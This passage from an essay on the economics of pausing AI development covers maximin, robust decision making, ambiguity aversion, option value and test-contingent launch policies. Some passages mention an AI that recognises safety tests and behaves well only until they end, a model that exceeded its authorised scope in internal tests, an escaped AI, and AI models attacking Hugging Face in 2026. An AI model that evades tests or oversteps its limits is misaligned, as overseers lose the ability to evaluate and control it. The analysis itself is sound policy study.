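Sunstein thinks the conditions are too strict to be very useful, because if we give up almost nothing by avoiding a catastrophe, everyone already agrees we should avoid it. He would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much we lose by preventing it. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million, with no known probabilities. Maximin would require banning it, but Sunstein would accept the technology because the possible loss is small. He would find maximin much more attractive if people could die in the worst case.

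This approach needs no probabilities, but it requires people to say roughly how much better one outcome is than another. For AI, they would have to compare extinction with the loss of cures that have not yet been invented.

Economists have objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin, since it would mean turning down a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth to avoid a 0.0001 percent chance of disaster. Sunstein answers that the objection assumes we know the probabilities, when maximin is for cases in which we don't. But he concedes that the objection has force when we know the probability lies in a low, narrow range. Someone who is confident that the risk from AI is between 0.02 and 0.05 percent shouldn't act as if catastrophe were certain.

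He also thinks complete ignorance is rare, and recommends break-even analysis when we know at least a range. This method suits the decision about a pause. With growth of 10 percent and a risk aversion of 2, a one-year pause had to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.19 percentage points to be worthwhile. Suppose the risk is between 1 and 30 percent and the pause would remove at least a fifth of it. The pause would then lower the risk by at least 0.2 points, so it is worthwhile anywhere in the range. If AI would also halve the death rate, the threshold rises to 0.64 points, and the pause is sure to be worthwhile only if the risk is above 3.2 percent.

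Maximin also works poorly when there are many dangers. Sunstein imagines a society that faces as many as 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious harms that are up to 90 percent likely. If it spends whatever it takes to prevent the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the other harms, even the most likely ones. A government that used maximin to justify pausing AI would have to explain why it wasn't making similar sacrifices to prevent engineered pandemics or nuclear war.

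Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He still considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. "And if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it," he concludes. This attitude is sensible for an unnecessary safety test, but much less so for a delay that results in millions of deaths.

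### Testing policies against many futures

*There is no core to precaution* argues against Gardiner that no single rule captures what careful people do, and finds better models of precaution in the varied practices of navigation. *Robust decision making*, a method developed at RAND, is closer to this kind of practical caution. Lempert (2019) explains in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that the method uses computers to improve decisions under deep uncertainty rather than to make better predictions. Analysts test a proposed policy in many possible futures, look for what its failures have in common, change the policy to deal with them, and test it again.

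A small invented example shows the procedure. It has four futures instead of thousands.

| Policy | AI is safe | AI is dangerous, but more research helps | AI is dangerous, and research doesn't help | A careless rival overtakes anyone who stops | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Pause | 90 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Pause, but resume if the rival gets close | 90 | 50 | 0 | 80 | 20 |

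An ordinary pause does well unless the rival overtakes. The analysts therefore add a condition that development resumes if the rival gets close. This makes the pause slightly less effective against dangerous AI, because a false alarm might end it too soon. The new policy isn't the best one in any future where the choice matters, but it is always close to the best, and the largest regret falls from 100 to 20.

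The condition works only if someone notices the rival in time. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, which proposes bringing these methods to AI policy, cautions that if everyone keeps their intelligence secret, warning signs may appear only when it is already time to react. An AI pause would face this problem, since a country that secretly kept developing AI would try to hide its progress.

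There has been little work of this kind on AI. The proposal's author had seen no computer modeling of AI governance that explored large numbers of futures. In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) used robust decision making to study automation. He tested 81 combinations of incentives and disincentives in thousands of simulated futures, which differed in how fast automation spreads and how much it raises productivity. All of the best-performing combinations strongly encouraged automation that improves what machines already do, which he distinguished from automation that takes over people's tasks.

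Sytsma judged policies by their effects on income and inequality, so we can't use his results to decide whether to pause AI to prevent extinction. But they show that the method can produce definite advice without a single forecast. They also suggest that a government might slow some uses of AI while encouraging others, an option we miss if we consider only pausing or continuing.

Recent papers propose the method for dangers from AI as well. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends it as an alternative to relying on contested forecasts. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that governments identify the capabilities they would need in a wide range of AI crises. Because they can't fund everything, they should prioritize capabilities that are useful in many futures or that protect cheaply against the worst ones. They should also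 agree in advance on signs that would make them revisit the plan. The paper warns that without such a process, governments may react to whichever danger is getting attention at the time.

By these standards, the ability to monitor large data centers looks easier to justify than an immediate pause. It would help governments respond to an escaped AI or enforce a later agreement, and it costs much less than stopping development. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and they say their strategy is not meant to restrict the pace of progress. But preparations alone may not be enough if a catastrophe would happen too quickly for anyone to respond.

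Robust decision making still requires judgment about which futures to include. Sytsma measures robustness partly by how often a policy achieves the desired results across his scenarios. If any payoff of at least 50 is acceptable in the example above, the ordinary pause succeeds in two of the four futures. If an analyst replaces the future with the careless rival by ten slightly different versions of it, the same pause succeeds in only two of 13. The analyst has given careless rivals more weight without learning anything new about them. Counting successes across futures implicitly assigns probabilities that nobody has to defend, so it is safer to use the method to find out how a policy could fail than to treat the policy's success rate as a measure of its quality.

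### The case against ambiguity aversion

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule treats unknown probabilities as a reason for extra caution, an attitude economists call *ambiguity aversion*. Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known examples in 1961. In one of them, an urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You draw one ball and can win $90.

Most people would rather bet on red, which has a known one-third chance of winning, than on black, whose chance is unknown. But if they can bet on two colors, they prefer black and yellow, whose combined chance is known, to red and yellow. No single probability for black fits both choices, because it would have to be below one third for the first and above one third for the second. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) describe a large experimental literature on such choices and consider this preference for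 known chances, called ambiguity aversion, ubiquitous in the real world.

Aversion to ambiguity may be a mistake even though it is common. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that if we accept Ellsberg's choices as rational, we also have to accept behavior that most economists would consider absurd, such as letting sunk costs affect decisions or preferring not to receive useful information.

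The urn shows how someone could want to avoid information. A person who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule values the bet on black and yellow at $60, because 60 of the 90 balls win, but values the bet on red and yellow at only $30, because there may be no yellow balls. Now suppose that after the draw, but before they choose, someone will truthfully announce whether the ball is yellow. Both bets win if it is. If the ball isn't yellow, red has at least a one-in-three chance and black may have none, so the person chooses the bet on red and yellow.

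Before the announcement, they can foresee that hearing it will lead them to choose a bet they now value at $30 over one they now value at $60. They should therefore be willing to pay almost $30 not to hear it, even though it is free and true.

A defender of the rule can reply that the person should decide in advance to bet on black and yellow and ignore the announcement. That avoids the payment, but it means keeping a bet that, under the rule, they should abandon once they know the ball isn't yellow. A government that followed the same rule could sometimes have reason to refuse a free safety test. This would be an odd result for supporters of a pause, who want one largely so that researchers can learn more.

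Critics of ambiguity aversion say we should act on a single probability even when the evidence is poor. Milton Friedman thought we could treat people as if they gave every event a probability, since their choices reveal one. Sunstein replies that we could also work out probabilities from his Labradors' choices, but this wouldn't show that the dogs know the odds. He is right that a probability inferred from someone's choices is little evidence about the world. But the same is true of the ends of a range of probabilities, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule can make the decision depend entirely on one end.

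In the original table, someone who considers every probability from 1 to 30 percent equally likely would use the average, 15.5 percent. Pausing then has an expected value of about 85.4, compared with 84.5 for continuing, so pausing is barely better. Someone who thinks the low end is much more likely might arrive at an average of 5 percent, which makes continuing better, with an expected value of 95 compared with 88.5 for pausing. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, both would pause, because the rule doesn't depend on which part of the range they think is more likely.

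## Is it worth waiting in order to learn more?

A government that pauses AI development can restart it a year later, but nobody can undo a launch that kills everyone. If people will know more in a year, still having the choice then is valuable, and economists call this value *option value*.

The idea that waiting has value when a decision can't be undone goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Suppose a company wants to build on a wilderness. If it leaves the land alone this year, it can still build next year, but if it builds now, it can't bring the wilderness back. Waiting can then be the best choice even if building looks slightly better on average, and even for someone who doesn't mind risk. The OECD calls the value of waiting "quasi-option value"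 and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

Waiting has option value only if people learn something during the wait and can act on it. They must also be able to bear the wait. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption now for consumption later. A patient who will die this year is an extreme case of this.

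### A test worth waiting for

Suppose an AI system has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. The table gives invented payoffs for launching it or abandoning it permanently, either now or after a year.

| | System is safe | System is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 100 | 0 |
| Give up now | 60 | 60 |
| Launch in a year | 95 | 0 |
| Give up in a year | 55 | 55 |

Launching now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100, or 80. Waiting a year and then launching regardless is worth 0.8 × 95, or 76.

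Now suppose that researchers can use the year to develop a test. It never raises a false alarm, and it catches 80 percent of dangerous systems. The developer launches if the system passes and gives up if it fails. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 55 = 84.8,

which is better than launching now. If the test catches a share *s* of dangerous systems, waiting is worth 76 + 11*s*, so it pays only if *s* is above 4/11, or about 36 percent.

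False alarms reduce the value of waiting because they lead the developer to give up some safe systems. If the test that catches 80 percent of dangerous systems also wrongly flags more than 15 percent of safe ones, launching now is better than waiting.

The result also depends on how likely danger seemed to begin with, because a developer who is already nearly sure either way gains little from a test. With the original test, waiting is best if the initial chance of danger is between about 10 and 69 percent. Below that range the developer should launch immediately, and above it the developer should give up immediately.

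In the example, a system that passes still has a 4.8 percent chance of being dangerous, because 4 percent of all systems are dangerous but pass, and 80 percent are safe and pass.

### Waiting can be irreversible too

The example assumes that the developer has the same options after a year. But a less careful rival might take the lead in the meantime and cause the catastrophe. If the chance of that is *q*, waiting is worth 84.8(1 − *q*), so launching now is better once *q* is above about 6 percent. A temporary pause might also become a permanent ban, as Bostrom warns. In this example, a ban would be less harmful than the catastrophe because giving up still yields 55, so waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a permanent ban is below 16 percent.

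The deaths that occur during a year's delay count against waiting. They are as irreversible as extinction, so the permanence of extinction isn't enough to justify a pause. But the survivors of a delay can still decide what to do about AI, which nobody could do after extinction. Waiting is worthwhile only if the benefit of being able to decide later, called option value, is large enough to make up for the deaths.

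### Slow adoption when damage is permanent

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. In the paper's model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI, whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to cause disasters, such as AI-aided cyberattacks or disinformation that harms democracy. If it does, some industries that have switched can't switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

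Let *O* and *N* be an industry's yearly output with the old and the new technology, and let *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ be their growth rates. The probability that a disaster is coming is μ, the rate at which it would arrive is λ, and η is the chance that the industry would be stuck. The damage is *d* times the new technology's output, and ρ is the discount rate. In the main case, where the two technologies are equally productive at the start, the industry should switch when

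*N* − *O* > μλη × [*O*/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (*d* − 1)*N*/(ρ − *g*ₙ)].

The left side is the industry's gain this year from switching. The right side is the probability of a disaster that traps the industry, multiplied by what the industry would then lose in all later years.

In their numerical example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20 percent, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the industries would be unable to switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. By the model's formula, the probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. Every industry should have adopted the new technology after about 40 years if it raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, and after almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

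Acemoglu and Lensman explain that a better technology should spread more slowly because faster growth also makes the damage grow faster and makes a short delay matter less in the long run. The size of the effect depends heavily on the discount rate of 4 percent. When *g*ₙ rises from 2.6 to 3.8 percent, 1/(ρ − *g*ₙ) rises from 71 to 500, so permanent damage counts seven times as much. The model can't handle growth above the discount rate, because the future would then have infinite value. So one can't plug in Amodei's forecast of 10 percent growth and conclude that AI should wait for centuries.

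The speed of learning also matters. If a disaster would arrive after five years on average instead of 20, the formula gives full adoption after about 21 years at the lower growth rate. The assumption that AI starts out no more productive than the old technology matters less than one might expect. If AI started out 20 percent more productive, full adoption would still take about 35 years.

Acemoglu and Lensman's finding that faster growth can justify slower adoption supports gradual deployment, with the most dangerous uses last, more than it supports a complete halt. They suggest that regulators could let low-risk industries use AI freely and keep it out of high-risk ones until people are more confident. Firms left to themselves would adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. If AI's benefits would exceed the damage even after a disaster, the finding no longer holds,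 and faster growth justifies faster adoption.

### Harms that only use reveals

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher made a similar assumption about the wilderness, that information arrives with time whatever people decide about building. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, doubts this is true of AI. A laboratory can test a drug before anyone sells it, but it can't easily find out what a social media algorithm will do to millions of people, or how students will respond to AI that writes essays.

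Gans's model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance that anyone notices in the first period equals the share of possible uses in which people adopt it. If nobody adopts AI during a pause, nobody learns whether it is harmful, and the pause only causes delay.

Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that a harmful AI does damage of 4, and that the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. If nobody could learn from adoption, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below 25 percent. If adoption reveals the harm and can be reversed, the limit rises to about 39 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 35 percent would expect to lose a little in the first period but gain more in the second from knowing what to do.

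If adoption is irreversible, the best choice may lie in between. A planner who puts the chance of harm at 20 percent should adopt AI in about 69 percent of uses in the first period, instead of all of them. At 27 percent, the planner should adopt it in about 45 percent of uses, instead of none. (These figures come directly from the model's payoffs, because two formulas in the 2024 manuscript contain algebra slips.)

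Gans summarizes how the chance to learn changes adoption in the first period. Optimists here are people who expect AI's benefits to exceed its harms.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for pessimists |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Pessimists speed up only if they aren't too pessimistic. At a 35 percent chance of harm, for example, irreversible adoption is not worth starting.

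Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* similarly recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can identify harms while they can still limit the damage. This is good advice for AI tutors or hiring software but bad advice for a system that might kill everyone, since a small experiment with such a system may not stay small. Gans is mainly concerned with familiar harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and distinguishes them from the catastrophic risks people associate with more general AI.

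His argument does count against a ban on using existing models. Under a halt to frontier training, people could keep learning from those models, but they would learn nothing directly about the more capable models it prevented.

### Speed limits that follow the evidence

People can learn about AI by using it and by waiting, and an AI company usually learns more than its regulator. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) looks for a rule that works well even if the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how much it cares about harm to others.

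The best rule in their model is an *adaptive speed limit*. In each period the regulator caps how far the company may scale up its technology, and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. The cap is the level the regulator would choose if it ran the company with the information it has. A pause is the case in which the cap stays at the current level.

The rule relies on the assumption that the company is more eager than society to proceed, because it gains more if the technology turns out well or suffers less if it turns out badly. The company is also assumed to know at least as much as the regulator. So if it goes slower than the cap allows, it has a reason, such as a worrying result in its own laboratory. A delay that is worthwhile for the company is even more worthwhile for society. On average, society therefore does at least as well as it would if the regulator made every decision.

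Many regulations fail because officials later have reason to abandon them. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, among the rules with their worst-case guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one a regulator would never have reason to replace partway through.

This is a strong result, but the regulator still has to answer the hardest question, which is how far it would go itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the limit for AI should be. Their model also has only one company. In a race, a company that gets a worrying result might press on for fear of losing to a rival, so the regulator couldn't count on it to slow down.

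Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The version of their paper that says this is dated June 2, 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The lack of serious harm by then is also weak evidence that the call was premature, since a risky decision can turn out well. Their argument about learning is better, since nobody could have studied the models of 2026 without building them.

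### A policy instead of a date

Bostrom's basic model gives a best date for launching superintelligence. In his model with safety tests, the developer should follow a policy for what to do after each result, because no single launch date is best.

In this model, the developer has a system ready to launch but doesn't know how dangerous it is. The chance that it would cause a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Safety research lowers the risk over time, and the developer runs a new test each time the risk has fallen by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment.

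Before any test, the average risk is 50 percent. Leaving aside improvements from safety research, passing one test lowers it to about 20 percent, and failing one raises it to about 80. Passing a second test after the first lowers it only to about 12 percent. The tests are good at identifying terrible systems but poor at distinguishing a system with a 10 percent risk from one with a 20 percent risk, because the first passes 90 percent of the time and the second 80 percent.

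The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing tests and wait longer if it keeps failing. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the expected delay is short but greater than zero, and the developer typically launches within a year or two unless the system was very dangerous to begin with. A fixed two-year pause would be too long for a system that passes every test and could be too short for one that keeps failing.

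### Would anyone obey a failed test?

Bostrom adds that the value of testing depends on whether the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. If a developer would launch whatever the test found, a pause for testing would waste a year. In the earlier example, if the chance that the developer acts on a failed test is *c*, waiting is worth 76 + 8.8*c*, which is better than launching now only if *c* is above about 45 percent.

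OpenAI acted on bad results more than once in 2026. It paused training in September. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This shows that a company can give up a valuable release because of a test, but OpenAI judged the results itself and could have decided otherwise.

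Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and under its new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It nevertheless postponed a major training run in November.

The new condition is defensible. If a pause would only let a less careful company take the lead, keeping the old promise could make the world more dangerous, and few people would expect Anthropic to keep it. But suppose three companies with this policy are within a few weeks of one another. None has a significant lead, so none pauses, even if all three find the same danger and would prefer that everyone stop. Pauses would be least likely in a close race, when companies have the strongest reasons to neglect safety. A company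 that judges its own lead also has an incentive to decide that the lead is too small.

A better commitment would be for each company to promise to stop if an outside evaluator finds a specified danger and the other companies stop too. No company would then lose ground to the others by keeping its word, though a foreign rival could still catch up. The evaluator needs enough access to find the danger, which is one reason Amodei's proposal to give outsiders the same access as employees matters. A government could make the promise binding and apply it to companies that refuse to join.

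The government would also have to promise to let development resume once a system passes. If companies expect officials to find new reasons for delay, they will have less incentive to report bad results or agree to tests. The regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model keeps its word because it wants only what is best for society, but real officials may fear being blamed for a disaster more than for a delay, as the history of drug approval suggests.

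Amodei proposes a fixed wait of 60 to 90 days before AI builds its own successor. Its value for learning depends on what evaluators do during the wait and on whether a bad result would extend it.

### When the warning comes too late

Waiting for evidence works only if the evidence arrives while people can still act on it. Gans concedes that by the time harms emerge, the dominant kind of AI may have advanced so far that switching to a safer kind is difficult or impossible. People can't learn from extinction after it happens, so they have to learn from tests and from smaller incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face.

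Tests may miss the systems that matter most, because a capable AI could recognize a test and behave well until it is over. Suppose half of the dangerous systems in the earlier example do this, and the test catches 80 percent of the others. It then catches only 40 percent of all dangerous systems. Waiting is worth 80.4, barely more than launching now, and a system that passes still has a 13 percent chance of being dangerous. A developer who doesn't know about the deception will think the chance is below 5 percent. The pause could then do harm, for example if this false confidence leads the developer to remove other safeguards.

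Warnings may also take longer to appear than the technology takes to become uncontrollable. Suppose clear warning signs would take three years on average to appear, and AI will go from today's abilities to being beyond control in 18 months. If the signs are equally likely to appear at any time, the chance of seeing them early enough is

1 − e^(−1.5/3) = 39 percent.

A one-year pause gives people 30 months instead of 18 and raises the chance to 57 percent. On these assumptions, a government that refuses to slow down until it sees clear signs will probably see them too late. As Gan notes about limits on risk, a late pause can't undo a violation that has already happened.

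That calculation assumes the signs appear as time passes. If they appear only as AI becomes more capable, we would learn nothing from an extra year at today's level, and the chance would stay at 39 percent. Learning more would then require increasing capability in small steps and studying each new system before building the next.

Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, before there is much evidence, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. A government that stops AI development for a year and finds no evidence of danger may struggle to win support for a second pause, even if the next generation of models is far more dangerous.
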